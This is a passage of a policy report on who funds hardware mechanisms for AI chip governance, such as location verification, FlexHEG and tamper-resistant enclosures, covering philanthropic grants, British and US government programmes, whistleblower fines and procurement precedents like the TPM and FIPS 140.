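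These are good results for identification, but location verification also depends on timing. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds. A smuggler who made the program 1% faster, for instance by overclocking the chip, would save 29 milliseconds. At about 100 kilometres per millisecond, the smuggler could then move the chip up to 2,900 kilometres further away without the reply arriving late. Tee and Happel acknowledge the problem in general terms and expect that several rounds of adversarial testing would be needed. They have also not yet shown that a fingerprint stays the same when a chip ages, heats up or travels.

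One published experiment does credit the Survival and Flourishing Fund. It was presented at the security conference BSides Las Vegas in *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (2025), where the speaker thanked the fund and the Good Forever Foundation for financial support without specifying a grant. The talk proposes that a GPU should physically destroy itself when somebody tampers with it. It argues that erasing the keys may not be enough, because an attacker with plenty of time could still study the chip or alter it.

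Licensed specialists tested small explosive charges on Nvidia P100s, an older data-centre GPU, in eight different arrangements. The blast destroyed the chip in four tests, knocked it loose in one, and left it intact or had no clear effect in the other three. The best arrangements worked very well, and most of the difference came from where the charge was placed. The speaker calls the approach suitable for immediate deployment, which goes too far. The specialists set off the charges themselves, whereas a product would need a sensor that does so reliably and never by mistake. It would also need a container that people could transport and handle without a special licence, which the speaker left for future work.

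Few data centres are likely to accept explosives in their servers while gentler options exist. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists several. The device could delete a key that the GPU needs to start up, blow fuses inside the chip, or erase calibration data that the chip's connections need to work. The device can also calculate the key from the physical properties of its enclosure, which it measures at each start-up. Cutting the enclosure changes those properties, so the key can't be recovered. After start-up, the sensors that measure the enclosure delete the key if they detect an intrusion.

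*NonSense* (Cetin, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2026) showed that ageing, temperature and deliberate attacks can all make anti-tamper sensors unreliable. The team is at Worcester Polytechnic Institute, one of the round's grantees, but credits the US National Science Foundation for the funding.

An enclosure also does not help if somebody altered the chip before it went inside. A modern AI chip consists of several pieces of silicon (chiplets) on a connecting layer called an interposer. An attacker might take these apart and reassemble them differently. *ChipletQuake* (2025) describes a way to detect this from inside the package. A circuit on one chiplet disturbs the shared power supply at many frequencies and measures the response, which changes if the neighbouring chiplets or the interposer change.

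The researchers tried this on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reprogram. To imitate tampering, they changed the number of connections between two chiplets from 129 to 133 and took 1,000 measurements of each version. The method could tell the two apart. It also detected a small malicious circuit on a neighbouring chiplet while the circuit was inactive. But reprogramming an FPGA only approximates physically altering a GPU, and the method needs measurements from a genuine chip for comparison.

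The largest grants have the fewest public results. Amodo Design and Earendil together received 63% of the money, but no prototype or test result under either name, or under Oregon State University's, appears to be publicly available. Security companies often keep their work confidential, the fund allowed some secrecy, and one of these grants may have paid for the destruction tests. But the fund asked for documented prototypes within a year, mainly under open licences, and that year had long passed by autumn 2026. A prototype that chipmakers and legislators cannot examine does little to help a funder influence them.

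The published work mostly covers components in early laboratory tests. A complete FlexHEG at readiness level 6 or 7 would combine a secure processor, an interlock and an enclosure on a real AI chip, and there is no public sign of one.

### Longview's call for nearer-term features

Longview Philanthropy's 2025 call was for less ambitious technology but had a potentially larger budget, of $2 million to $10 million. It covered the prototypes, enclosures, adversarial tests and conferences mentioned earlier, plus a focused research organisation to build FlexHEGs.

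Longview Philanthropy accepted applications until 6 June 2025. Applicants first submitted an expression of interest of at most 300 words, and those who went on to a full application could expect a decision within three months. Every proposal had to apply to current hardware, specifically leading Nvidia GPUs, and have the potential to work in clusters of tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Longview preferred firmware updates and retrofits over new silicon because it expected AI to advance quickly and wanted features in use within a few years.

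These conditions suit donors, who cannot influence the next generation of chips but can buy the current one. They also brought the research closer to what the US government wanted. Longview listed enforcement of export controls among its main aims and put location verification first among the features it described. Applicants could publish an open-source version or offer location checks as a service to chip owners and data centres.

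Two other priorities had a good chance of progress without a chipmaker's help. One was a bandwidth limiter, a device that restricts how fast data can leave the machines where a company keeps its model weights. A large model's weights take up hundreds of gigabytes, while its ordinary answers are short. If a model occupies 500 gigabytes and the limiter lets out 100 kilobytes a second, a thief would need about 58 days to copy it, even with no other traffic. A basic limiter is easy to write in software, but it is hard to make one that a dishonest employee or a foreign intelligence service can't switch off. Longview suggested contests between teams building limiters and teams trying to break them.

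The other was a set of sensors to measure a chip's power consumption, heat or electromagnetic emissions from outside. These measurements might reveal how much computation a chip has performed, or whether it is training a model or running one. A data centre could install the sensors without changing the chip. The measurements could also reveal more than a treaty requires, so Longview asked for designs that capture only the necessary information.

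Designers of enclosures still had to decide whether to enclose a chip, a circuit board, a tray or a whole rack, and they had to allow for both air and liquid cooling. A larger enclosure protects more of the connections between components, but technicians have to open it more often. Longview also invited proposals to plan a bigger effort on tamper resistance, such as a DARPA programme, which suggests that it saw philanthropic funding partly as preparation for government funding.

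The most ambitious item was the focused research organisation, which was to produce working FlexHEGs within two to three years. Longview wanted people with industry experience to lead its full-time team. The argument for a single team is that the parts depend on one another. For example, the enclosure limits how much heat the secure processor can give off, and the processor controls how the enclosure responds to an intrusion. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's round had spread such work over eight grantees, and someone would still have had to integrate their work.

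Even so, the proposed grant of $2 million to $10 million looks tight. At $400,000 a year per engineer, $10 million would employ eight to twelve people for two to three years, and $2 million would employ about two. A non-profit might pay less, but it would then compete with chipmakers for the same specialists. Longview described its grant as seed funding, so the organisation would need other backers before it finished the work. Another team would also have to take over afterwards, because a FlexHEG that blocks the chip unless it is updated every three months can't depend on a team that disbands after three years.

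The results are unclear. The closed call for proposals lists no awards and no research organisation that came out of it, and its budget is still only the amount the funder said it intended to spend. A public list of Longview's grants would do more than another call for proposals to show what philanthropy has achieved in this field.

Another possible source is the Foundational Research Grants programme of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. It pays outside technical teams to study questions about AI and national security. The Shareway's *Foundational Research Grants*, an entry in a directory of funding opportunities, lists hardware-based mechanisms as one of the programme's three priorities, with particular interest in whether AI chips could feasibly be used to govern AI. That is a design-stage question, so a team with such a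 grant might show that a feature could work, or why it couldn't, but would probably leave the engineering to others.

### Why grants stop before product integration

Longview told applicants that major chipmakers might eventually design and manufacture whatever is deployed. It saw four ways for outsiders to contribute: building something usable soon and perhaps selling it to chipmakers, demonstrating that an idea works, answering specific technical questions, or writing protocols for the software that would use the feature. Only the first can lead to a product, and that usually requires the chipmaker's agreement.

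How much agreement a feature needs depends on where it is implemented. *Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), a technical report for the British research agency ARIA, divides possible changes to an AI chip into software, firmware, retrofitted hardware and integrated hardware. An outside team faces a different obstacle with each.

| Type of change | What a grant can pay for | What stands in the way |
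|---|---|---|
| Software | A complete service for cooperative owners | A dishonest owner can remove or alter it |
| Firmware | A design and a demonstration | The chip accepts only code that the chipmaker has signed |
| Retrofitted hardware | Enclosures, external sensors and tests of both | Owners and chipmakers must accept the effects on cooling, repairs and warranties |
| Integrated hardware | An open design and tests on an FPGA | Only the chipmaker can put it into a chip |

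Firmware shows the problem most clearly, because a modern GPU checks the chipmaker's digital signature before it runs new firmware. This protects owners against malicious code, but it also keeps out useful governance features written by a non-profit. The chipmaker can't lend out its signing key, because anyone with the key could install anything on millions of chips. Its own engineers have to review the code, test it on every supported product and take responsibility for failures. A donor could offer to pay for their time, but a company that earns billions from each product has little use for a few million dollars.

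Outsiders also work with incomplete information. Tee and Happel developed their fingerprinting program largely by trial and error because Nvidia does not publish the details of how its GPUs work. They expect that knowing those details would greatly help with security testing too. An independent team can attack a chip without the chipmaker's documents, as real smugglers would have to, but it may miss weaknesses that a better-informed state would find. A test that finds no weaknesses is therefore weaker evidence that the chip is secure than it appears.

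Cost is a serious obstacle for the demanding features. The entire FlexHEG round was worth 5% to 14% of the $30 million to $80 million calculated earlier for adequate hardware security at a leading firm. Cost is a much smaller obstacle for location verification, because the firmware might cost under $1 million, less than the grant to Amodo Design. Donors could easily have paid for it, but they had no way to make Nvidia install it.

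A grant also cannot change a chipmaker's product plans, so even an excellent prototype may miss a chip generation. A donor can reduce the delay by paying for adversarial tests before the company settles its next design. This is probably the best use of philanthropic money after the first prototypes. Chipmakers have good reason to test their own products but less reason to publish the failures, which legislators need to know about before they write a requirement.

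Grants to companies such as TamperSec offer a partial way around the obstacle. If AI developers buy enclosures to protect their model weights, sales can pay for manufacturing and support, and the company may attract venture capital. This conflicts somewhat with the donors' wish for openness, since investors prefer technology that competitors cannot copy. The Survival and Flourishing Fund required open licences by default. Longview also strongly preferred open-source results but would support companies with viable plans to sell their technology, without taking a share of the business. Longview's policy seems better for enclosures, which need a manufacturer for years after the grant ends. Openness matters more for the secure processor in a FlexHEG, which foreign governments would have to trust.

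### Who sets the agenda

Some people may object that such a small group should not decide how the world's AI chips might one day be controlled. The concern is reasonable, because Tallinn supplied about two-thirds of the money in the FlexHEG round and co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which supplied another quarter. Only four people made the recommendations, and two of them remain anonymous. The fund also assumed that advanced AI could be catastrophic and that hardware controls are a promising response. People who thought the danger was exaggerated, or who worried more about governments abusing such controls, would have had little reason to apply.

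CSET is only partly independent of this network. It started in 2019 largely with money from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grantmaker that shares many of the network's concerns about AI.

A shared outlook can distort research even if everyone is honest. Donors who want a treaty between rival states may pay for FlexHEG when a simpler feature would do more good. Grantees who hope for another grant may be slow to report that an idea has failed. Foreign buyers may also trust a device less if its funders campaign for restrictions on AI.

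The donors can reasonably reply that the early research might not have happened without a few committed funders, since under the public-good argument companies had little reason to pay for it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund welcomed projects that would stress-test FlexHEG designs or challenge the assumptions behind them, and its method let a single enthusiastic recommender get an unusual project funded. Open licences let critics inspect the results. Donors also cannot put anything into a chip without a chipmaker's consent or a law.

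That last point is the strongest, and events so far support it. The donors of 2024 wanted a system that would make it unnecessary to track where chips are, but Congress later considered a bill to track them. The reply is less convincing on the choice of research. A method that protects disagreement among four recommenders has limited value if the funders chose all four for their interest in the same idea. Publishing the results, including the failures, would help more, because outsiders could then judge the work without having to trust its funders.

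## Government research money since 2024

Governments can fund much larger and longer research programmes than the donors behind the FlexHEG round can. Public agencies in Britain and the United States spend tens of millions on secure hardware, but little of that money is clearly for governance features.

Most of the relevant government research money since 2024 pays for hardware that protects a device's owner against outsiders. Governance features need many of the same components, so general programmes can still help develop them. But somebody then has to adapt the results and retest them against an owner who is trying to defeat them.

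### ARIA and other British programmes

ARIA has unusually close ties to the people who proposed FlexHEG. Two of its staff, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple, co-wrote the 2024 report with Petrie and Aarne, who then wrote their 2025 technical report for the agency. Both reports are design work. ARIA's two main programmes in this area have other purposes, but each could help a FlexHEG project.

Safeguarded AI, which Ammann later directed, has a budget of £59 million, according to ARIA's *Funded projects*. It pays mathematicians and computer scientists to develop ways to prove that a system will behave as specified. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes eight newer projects, worth £22 million, that test whether AI can help write such proofs for commercial software and hardware. A proof like this could reassure governments that have to rely on a FlexHEG by showing that the firmware in its secure processor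 contains no exploitable mistakes, but it would not show whether somebody could drill through the enclosure.

One small grant has a more promising title, "Hardware-Level AI Safety Verification". ARIA's *Trust Everything, Everywhere* lists it among the agency's "opportunity seeds", speculative projects that initially get up to £500,000. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester and Mirco Giacobbe of the University of Birmingham lead the project. But most of the neighbouring seeds are mathematical, and Giacobbe's other ARIA project is about formal certificates, so the grant may fund proofs that an AI system runs safely on its hardware rather than ways for outsiders to check how a chip is used.

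The other large programme is ARIA's *Scaling Trust*, with nearly £50 million. It aims to help AI agents, programs that act on a user's behalf, coordinate securely. Like a treaty inspector, an agent dealing with a stranger's computer needs some reason to believe what that computer reports, so the programme includes hardware. ARIA told applicants that it would accept research on tamper-resistant hardware, and that it expected the programme's technologies to start at readiness levels 3 to 5 and aimed to bring them to level 7. The FlexHEG round had set almost the same target.

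The grants are also large enough for serious engineering. ARIA's (2026) call for proposals offered £100,000 to £3 million for projects of 3 to 18 months. For fundamental research, the agency planned to support three centres and 4 to 12 other teams. Each centre would receive £2 million to £3 million, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's funding notice, *ARIA*. In summer 2026, ARIA also invited proposals for about ten more seeds, again worth up to £500,000 each. Innovate UK Business Connect lists tamper-evident materials and tools for designing cryptographic hardware among the subjects.

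A team working on FlexHEG enclosures could plausibly have applied to either call, but ARIA's interest so far has been much broader than AI chips. Before launching Scaling Trust, it paid for 14 short exploratory projects on subjects such as supply-chain records, robots and molecular memory. None of their titles mentions chip governance.

Other British money goes to hardware security in general. In *£21 million backing for technology to stop cyberattackers*, UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, describes its support for CHERI, a processor design that stops a program from reaching outside the memory it is allowed to use. Almost £15 million will help three companies put CHERI into products, and £6.1 million will pay for supporting software and tools. So public money can fund product integration, the stage at which philanthropic grants stopped. It can do so here because the three companies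 make chips and want to sell the feature, though none of them is a rival to Nvidia.

In June 2026 the UK government announced a £120 million programme to help British companies design and test new AI chips. At least £20 million will expand a laboratory, run by ARIA and CommonAI, where companies can show that their technology works. The programme's purpose is industrial, but officials could use it to require that each subsidised chip have a unique key and secure storage for it. These features cost little to include early in a design and may be impossible to add later.

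The UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI models for the government, also gives grants. Its 2024 and 2025 funding calls focused on the behaviour of AI models, safeguards against misuse and society's resilience, not on chips.

### What the United States has recommended, funded and withdrawn

In July 2025, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan made the clearest American statement on governance features. It recommended that the Commerce Department, the White House science office and the National Security Council work with industry to explore using new and existing location verification features on advanced AI chips to keep the chips out of countries of concern. The plan provided no money, because only Congress can appropriate funds, but it gave chipmakers a reason to think a mandate was more likely.

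The Defense Department has funded similar technology for its own reasons. In 2024 CNAS suggested that the Microelectronics Commons, the department's prototyping programme, could build governance features. *Secure Edge/Internet of Things (SE IoT) Projects* (2025), a department list, describes five security projects that a FlexHEG team would find useful. Together they are worth about $17 million, or four times the FlexHEG round.

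| Project | Budget | What the team is developing | Possible use in a governed chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-V | $7.8 million | A hardened processor on its own chiplet | The secure processor in a FlexHEG |
| GUARD | $4.8 million | A security module for commercial Nvidia GPUs | Checks that must succeed before the GPU starts work |
| IMCRYPTO | $2.8 million | Circuits that encrypt data inside memory | Cheaper encryption between chips |
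| SAMSE | $1.0 million | A survey of advanced chip packages and ways to test them | Preparation for adversarial tests |
| PoSiP | $0.6 million | A printable ink that destroys electronics | Disabling a chip after tampering |

GUARD comes closest to a governed AI chip. The defence company Northrop Grumman leads the project and buys the GPUs from Nvidia. GUARD's module must confirm that the surroundings are safe before the GPU may process sensitive data. The University of Maryland looks for vulnerabilities, and the research organisation Battelle models the security. The team expects to raise the technology from readiness level 2 or 3 to level 5, which roughly means that a component works in a realistic environment.

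The military must also guard against physical attack, because an enemy can capture equipment on a battlefield. That makes GUARD a better model for governance than most commercial security products. But the armed forces install the module themselves and want it to work, whereas a smuggler may have had a chip for months, unobserved, and can practise on spares.

The other projects are at an early stage or have narrow aims. ARC-V is to run for three years, with the first year devoted to design and a demonstration on an FPGA. The IMCRYPTO team hopes to encrypt data five times as fast as existing circuits, using a sixtieth of the energy. If it succeeds, FlexHEG's encryption could use much less than the 3% of an H100's capacity that Petrie and colleagues estimated. However, the Pentagon chose these goals with missiles and sensors in mind rather than data centres.

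Civilian research agencies have also funded parts of this work. The National Science Foundation (NSF), for example, paid for the Worcester Polytechnic Institute study of anti-tamper sensors. DARPA has funded secure processors since long before 2024, and in 2017 it began a programme on hardware that resists whole classes of software attack. It is unclear whether DARPA has started the larger tamper-resistance effort that Longview Philanthropy hoped to prepare for. NIST mostly works through standards and workshops, and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation mainly evaluates AI models.

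The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 supplied far more research money, and CNAS had hoped that the National Semiconductor Technology Center would use some of it to move governance features from the laboratory to industry. In August 2025 the Commerce Department moved to take back $7.4 billion set aside for Natcast, the non-profit that ran the center. None of that money had been earmarked for governance features, but its withdrawal removed the institution that CNAS had in mind.

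The department is still making large awards from the CHIPS research budget. The US Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Announces Definitive Agreement with SandboxAQ*, a June 2026 press release, describes a $500 million award for discovering new materials, including magnets without rare earths and replacements for persistent chemicals. That is at least six times the $30 million to $80 million calculated earlier as the cost of adequate hardware security at a leading chip firm. A shortage of public money therefore does not explain the lack of a governance programme. Officials have preferred to spend the money on making American chip production less dependent on China.

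### Europe and China

European governments are also paying for chip research with industrial aims. In September 2026, the German innovation agency SPRIND and its Dutch counterpart NADI announced a €40 million competition to speed up chip design with AI (Hart, 2026, *SPRIND, NADI Launch €40M AI-Native Chip Design Challenge*). "Verification" is one of the competition's main subjects, but in chip design the word means checking for errors before manufacture.

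The competition's format would work well for funding governance features. Seven teams receive €2.6 million each, and three finalists then receive €7 million each, all within 20 months. In a contest for tamper-resistant enclosures, the first payment would let small companies take part, and independent attackers could help choose the finalists. About half the money would go to designs that had survived an attack.

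It is unclear whether the European Union or China has paid for governance features specifically. China has a reason to study them, since its regulator has questioned Nvidia about alleged tracking functions. Research on detecting such functions would be ordinary security research, even if the same laboratories later helped check chips under a treaty.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which warned that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop these tools.

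Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains why such tools might be needed. Many people in the industry think that progress may soon have to slow down, but no company can slow down alone without falling behind. A company that could check its rivals' training runs would risk less by agreeing to a limit. Workload attestation and FlexHEG are meant to make such checks possible, including between companies in rival countries.

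The letter's request does not mention chips, hardware or verification, or specify a sum or an agency to spend it. Fortune called the letter's language careful and slightly vague. The broad wording probably helped attract signatures from people who disagree about methods, but it gives officials nothing specific to fund. They could respond with model evaluations or diplomatic meetings and reasonably claim to have done what the letter asked.

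The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that the signatories asked for preparation, not an immediate slowdown. That request is the letter's strongest link to chip governance, because the engineering takes years and a government that waits for an agreement will have nothing ready to verify it. The letter might have been more useful if it had named the Commerce Department and asked for, say, $50 million over three years to find out whether attestation on existing GPU clusters can withstand a covert adversary. It is unclear whether the government has funded any of the preparation the signatories asked for.

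### Using fines to pay for enforcement

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the Senate passed in May 2026 and sent to the House of Representatives, would create an Export Compliance Accountability Fund from fines for export violations. Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports that the fund is for rewarding whistleblowers and mentions no spending on research, though such fines could in principle pay for technology that catches smugglers.

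Under the bill, a person whose original information led to a successful case could receive 10% to 30% of the fines collected. The Bureau of Industry and Security would have 120 days from enactment to open a secure website for reports, and it would have to begin a formal investigation of each credible report within 60 days. The bill would also protect informants from dismissal and harassment.

The sums could be large. The office of Senator Mike Rounds, who introduced the bill, cited reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with transactions of more than $100 million each. If a company paid a $200 million fine, the informant would receive $20 million to $60 million. If Congress reserved 5% of the same fine for research, that would provide $10 million, the upper limit of Longview's budget for its entire call.

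Fines would be an awkward way to fund engineers. They arrive unpredictably, often after years of litigation, and they would shrink if governance features deterred smuggling. A fund built from fines could more easily pay for occasional prizes or tests than for a permanent team.

The whistleblower scheme may also compete with governance features for political support, because it needs no new technology. Moving thousands of chips involves warehouse workers, drivers and accountants, and any of them might report it for a reward of several million dollars. But the scheme works only if somebody comes forward. Enforcement would be better with both, because location verification can expose a shipment that everyone involved has kept secret, and an informant can explain why a chip that should be in Malaysia has stopped responding to location checks.

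### Test facilities and standards

Public money especially suits adversarial testing, which has to continue for as long as attackers keep improving. ARIA is already building a testing facility for AI agents, the Scaling Trust Arena. It will hold open competitions in which some systems try to cooperate while others try to exploit them. Innovate UK Business Connect advertised a contract of up to £10 million over up to three years to build and run the Arena, and ARIA plans a prize pool of several million pounds. One of the three contractors is Amodo Design, which was due to receive the largest grant in the FlexHEG round.

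The Arena will not test governed chips, but its funding model would suit a laboratory that did. A contract pays for permanent staff and equipment, and prizes attract outsiders with methods the staff would not have thought of. A chip laboratory would also need a supply of GPUs to destroy. Its staff could attack each new firmware version on release and give the chipmaker time to fix any weakness before publishing the result. At £10 million over three years, the laboratory would cost about as much each year as the whole FlexHEG round, and few charities could sustain that for a decade.

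A government laboratory might also get better information. Under a confidentiality agreement, Nvidia might show a national laboratory internal documents that it would not give to a small non-profit team. Intelligence agencies, which know how other states attack hardware, could advise the testers. The disadvantage is secrecy. A classified test may convince the Commerce Department that a feature works, but it cannot convince a foreign buyer, and an agency that finds a weakness may want to exploit it instead of reporting it.

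Standards are another good use of public funds. Legislators cannot sensibly require a "secure" location check unless engineers have agreed on what it must withstand. A published standard could specify the attacker's budget and time, and the acceptable rate of false alarms. Like a published design, it would be a public good in the economic sense.

Governments could also pay to run a finished system, such as the landmark network for location verification. Its yearly cost would be modest by the standards of export enforcement, and officials would have a direct use for the readings.

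### Delays and political risk

ARIA was designed to move faster than other government bodies, but its timetable is slow by the AI industry's standards. Two of its staff helped propose FlexHEG in August 2024. The agency published its plan for Scaling Trust in 2025 and took applications until March 2026. It planned to open the Arena in the third quarter of 2026 but now expects to do so in early 2027. A hardware team that began an 18-month project in the summer of 2026 would finish around the end of 2027, more than three years after the FlexHEG report.

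If Congress passed the Chip Security Act with its original 180-day deadline, a research programme that started afterwards would be too late to help with the first version. Governments therefore have to fund the work before they know whether it will be needed, when the spending is hardest to justify.

New governments can also abandon what their predecessors started. The Commerce Department tried to recover Natcast's money within months of a change of president. In June 2025 it had already removed "safety" from the US AI Safety Institute's name and given the institute more emphasis on competitiveness. A serious programme on tamper resistance might run for five years, so it would face at least one American presidential election. Spreading the work across several agencies would offer some protection but make the parts harder to integrate.

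Amin and Wichers found in *Dominic Cummings’ "moonshot" agency awarded £52m to US tech firms* that the British research agency ARIA had given more than £50 million to American technology companies and venture capital projects. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science and technology committee, asked how this served the agency's legal duty to benefit the UK. ARIA replied that over 80% of its funding goes to teams based in Britain and that its contracts bring the benefits of foreign projects back to the country.

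Spending on chip governance would be harder to defend on those grounds. Nvidia, the company best placed to integrate a feature, is American, and the security benefits would reach every country. A British minister might struggle to explain why taxpayers should pay for work on Nvidia's products. Governments therefore face the same public-good problem that discourages chipmakers, since each would prefer another to pay.

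### Will other countries trust the result?

Foreign distrust matters less for export controls than for a treaty. Only American officials need to trust a location check that shows whether a chip has reached China, though a suspicious buyer may still choose another supplier. Under a treaty, China would have to rely on the same hardware, and it has little reason to accept a security module that the Pentagon paid for.

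Petrie and colleagues propose a FlexHEG that would never send information to anyone without the owner's permission and could work in a data centre with no outside connection. Owners could compile the firmware themselves from published code to confirm that nobody had added a hidden function. Inspectors from all sides might monitor the factories that make the secure processors, partly through random checks.

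Control over updates is more difficult. Suppose five governments, including China, hold signing keys and any three can approve new rules. No government could change the rules alone, but the other four could outvote China. If all five had to agree, any one of them could block an urgent security fix, and a long deadlock would disable chips that need an update every three months. Petrie and colleagues suggest letting owners return to a permanently approved set of basic rules, such as a limit on cluster size. A deadlock would then loosen the controls without shutting down the world's data centres.

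These safeguards make the source of the money less important, but it still matters because the funder chooses the engineers and the laboratories that test the design, and a rival will wonder what they left out. Joint funding would help, as SPRIND and NADI have shown on a small scale, but the United States and China are unlikely to share a research budget soon. A more realistic arrangement is for each country to pay its own laboratories to attack the same open design. The laboratories could keep their methods secret and report only whether they had broken it. A laboratory might conceal a weakness it found for later use, so each side would have to rely mainly on its own tests.

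## Procurement rules for government computing

A government that buys chips can make a governance feature a condition of the sale, whereas one that only funds research still has to persuade a chipmaker to use the results. The vendor recovers the cost of the feature in the price, so public money pays for product integration, the stage where grants usually stop. The vendor earns nothing until it delivers, which makes this a form of pull funding. Unlike an advance market commitment, it involves only computers that the government needs anyway.

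### When one customer's requirement reaches everyone

After developing a feature for one customer, the vendor has to decide whether to put it in everything it sells. Suppose it makes N chips a year and sells n of them to the government. The feature adds u to the cost of making each chip, and a separate government version costs S a year in extra design, testing and stock. L is again the expected loss from customers who buy elsewhere because of the feature. Including the feature everywhere is cheaper if

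u × (N − n) + L < S

In a hypothetical example, a company makes 5 million chips a year and sells 100,000 of them to the government, which requires a governance feature that costs the company $5 a chip. Adding the feature to all the other chips would cost $24.5 million a year. If the feature needs its own circuits, making a separate version for the government might cost $150 million a year, so the company would put the feature in every chip. If the feature is only firmware, a separate version might cost $2 million, so the company would include the feature only in the government's chips. It would do the same with a feature that needs its own circuits if it expected to lose $200 million in foreign sales by putting the feature in every chip.

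A middle course is to build the circuits into every chip but switch them on only for buyers who ask. This does not address smuggling at first, but a later mandate could take effect through a firmware update, without waiting for a new chip generation.

Nvidia already keeps a separate version of some software for governments. According to Nvidia's *Government-Ready AI Enterprise Software*, this version has the same functions and performance as the ordinary one but a more secure base and a stricter maintenance process. Licensed customers can select it from a catalogue. The additions are ordinary cybersecurity measures that other customers can do without. Location verification on current chips could likewise be limited to a government version that other customers don't need to use.

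### The Trusted Platform Module

The Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is the best-known security chip that governments have required. It usually sits on a computer's motherboard, stores cryptographic keys and certificates, and can help show whether someone has altered the software that starts the machine. An industry consortium, the Trusted Computing Group, formed in 2003 to write common standards for such hardware.

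In March 2006, the US Army bought its first Dell and Gateway laptops with version 1.2 of the Trusted Platform Module (TPM). Nextgov's *Army requires security hardware for all PCs* (2006) reported that July that the Army was about to require the module in all new computers. A year later, a memo from the Department of Defense's chief information officer, *Encryption of Sensitive Unclassified Data at Rest on Mobile Computing Devices* (2007), extended the rule to the whole department. The rule covered new servers, desktops, laptops and handheld devices "where such technology is available". Anyone who bought a machine without a TPM when one was available had to justify the decision in writing.

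By then the module was widespread. Route Fifty's *Presumed sensitive* (2007), published a month after the memo, described it as built into virtually all computers shipped to companies and governments. The consortium had formed about four years earlier, and the department-wide rule came at the end of that period. The Department of Defense's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2008) cited the module's wide availability as one reason for requiring it.

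Other factors probably mattered more. Microsoft was about to release Windows Vista, with security functions that used the module. In 2006, the research firm IDC was already forecasting that 80% of laptops would have one by 2009. Trusted Computing Group's *Enterprise Security* mentions that large American companies also required TPMs in their tenders, though the group has an interest in making demand look strong. The Army's early orders may have encouraged manufacturers, but nobody can credit the Pentagon with the whole change.

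More unusually, the rule made the Pentagon buy hardware before it had a use for it. In 2006 the Army had not fully integrated the module with its software, and an Army official told Nextgov that the Army was "pre-positioned with the hardware". The Defense Department also wanted the module in place for future programs. Neither the Army nor the department retrofitted old computers, so coverage grew only as fast as they replaced them. A similar rule for AI chips could require a unique key and secure storage now, and leave the landmarks and licences for later.

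The requirement has also lasted. NSA's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Use Cases* (2024) cites a current Defense Department instruction that requires the module in many devices, and recommends version 2.0 or later. In separate guidance, the NSA tells buyers of national security systems to include the requirement in their orders. Buyers can then use keys in the module and certificates from the manufacturer to check that nobody tampered with the machines in transit. Consumers got a strong push much later, in 2021, when Microsoft required TPM 2.0 for Windows 11.

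### FIPS 140 and the value of a test

FIPS 140 is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data. NIST first issued it in 1994. A vendor sends its module to an accredited laboratory, and if the module passes, NIST validates it. Federal agencies that encrypt sensitive data must use validated modules, so a vendor who skips the test loses those customers.

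The Pentagon's 2007 memo shows how quickly the government can buy once such a test exists. After a series of government laptops were lost or stolen, the White House budget office told agencies in June 2006 to protect sensitive data. Two months later the Defense Department formed a team, which grew to include 20 parts of the department, 18 other federal agencies and NATO. The team agreed on technical requirements, surveyed the market and held a competition. By June 2007 the government had awarded ten contracts for encryption products, potentially worth more than $79 million in total.

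That took only a year because companies were already selling validated products. Large orders also brought discounts of up to 85%, and state and local governments could buy on the same terms. Microsoft's disk encryption, BitLocker, had not yet been validated, so the Department of Defense told its staff in 2008 not to use it for sensitive data until it was. Officials hoped that the same pressure would lead makers of mobile email devices to seek validation.

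The department had no central budget for any of this. Each part had to find the money itself, and officials expected contractors to include the cost of encryption in their prices. The drawback is that a unit that pays for a security feature has less to spend on everything else. Lackey (2026), in *The Pentagon’s AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, describes the same problem today. Most military command software competes with training and maintenance for money, and a White House request for $87.6 billion in emergency spending included no dedicated funds for the AI software that the president had just ordered the Pentagon to adopt. Lackey's company sells such software, but the point about budgets is sound.

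The highest level of FIPS 140 covers physical attack, and the IBM and Private Machines devices mentioned earlier had reached it. An agency that wanted a tamper-resistant enclosure for GPUs could start from the tests for that level instead of writing its own, though it would still have to adapt them to hotter hardware and a hostile owner.

TPMs and validated encryption also had an advantage that governance features lack. They protect the computer's owner, so foreign customers had reasons to want them and L was small. Nvidia uses its work for American agencies to help sell abroad, mapping its government-ready software to security frameworks in countries including Canada, Germany, Japan and South Korea. A location check that the Pentagon had specified would be much harder to sell to foreign customers.

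### The defence authorisation acts

The annual National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, came closest to setting hardware conditions for government AI. The main provision on this, reproduced in full in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), requires the Secretary of Defense to develop a security framework for the department's AI systems. The Secretary must then change the department's contracting rules so that companies that develop, store or host those systems have to follow the framework. It must cover theft, tampering, counterfeit parts and disloyal employees. For the most capable systems, contractors must provide protection similar to that of national security systems.

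The section covers ordinary cybersecurity. Its examples of what needs protection are source code, model weights, training data and software, and it does not mention location verification, licensing or workload attestation. But it also covers "all associated components", and counterfeit parts are a hardware problem. Officials could use that wording to require GPUs with a signed identity that the buyer can check on delivery. Government purchases would then pay for one of the things that location verification needs.

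It is doubtful that they will. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, point out that the department must weigh any requirement against the drawbacks of slowing AI down. They contrast this with a January 2026 memo in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth put speed first. The department had to give Congress a progress report by 16 June 2026, but it is unclear whether it did.

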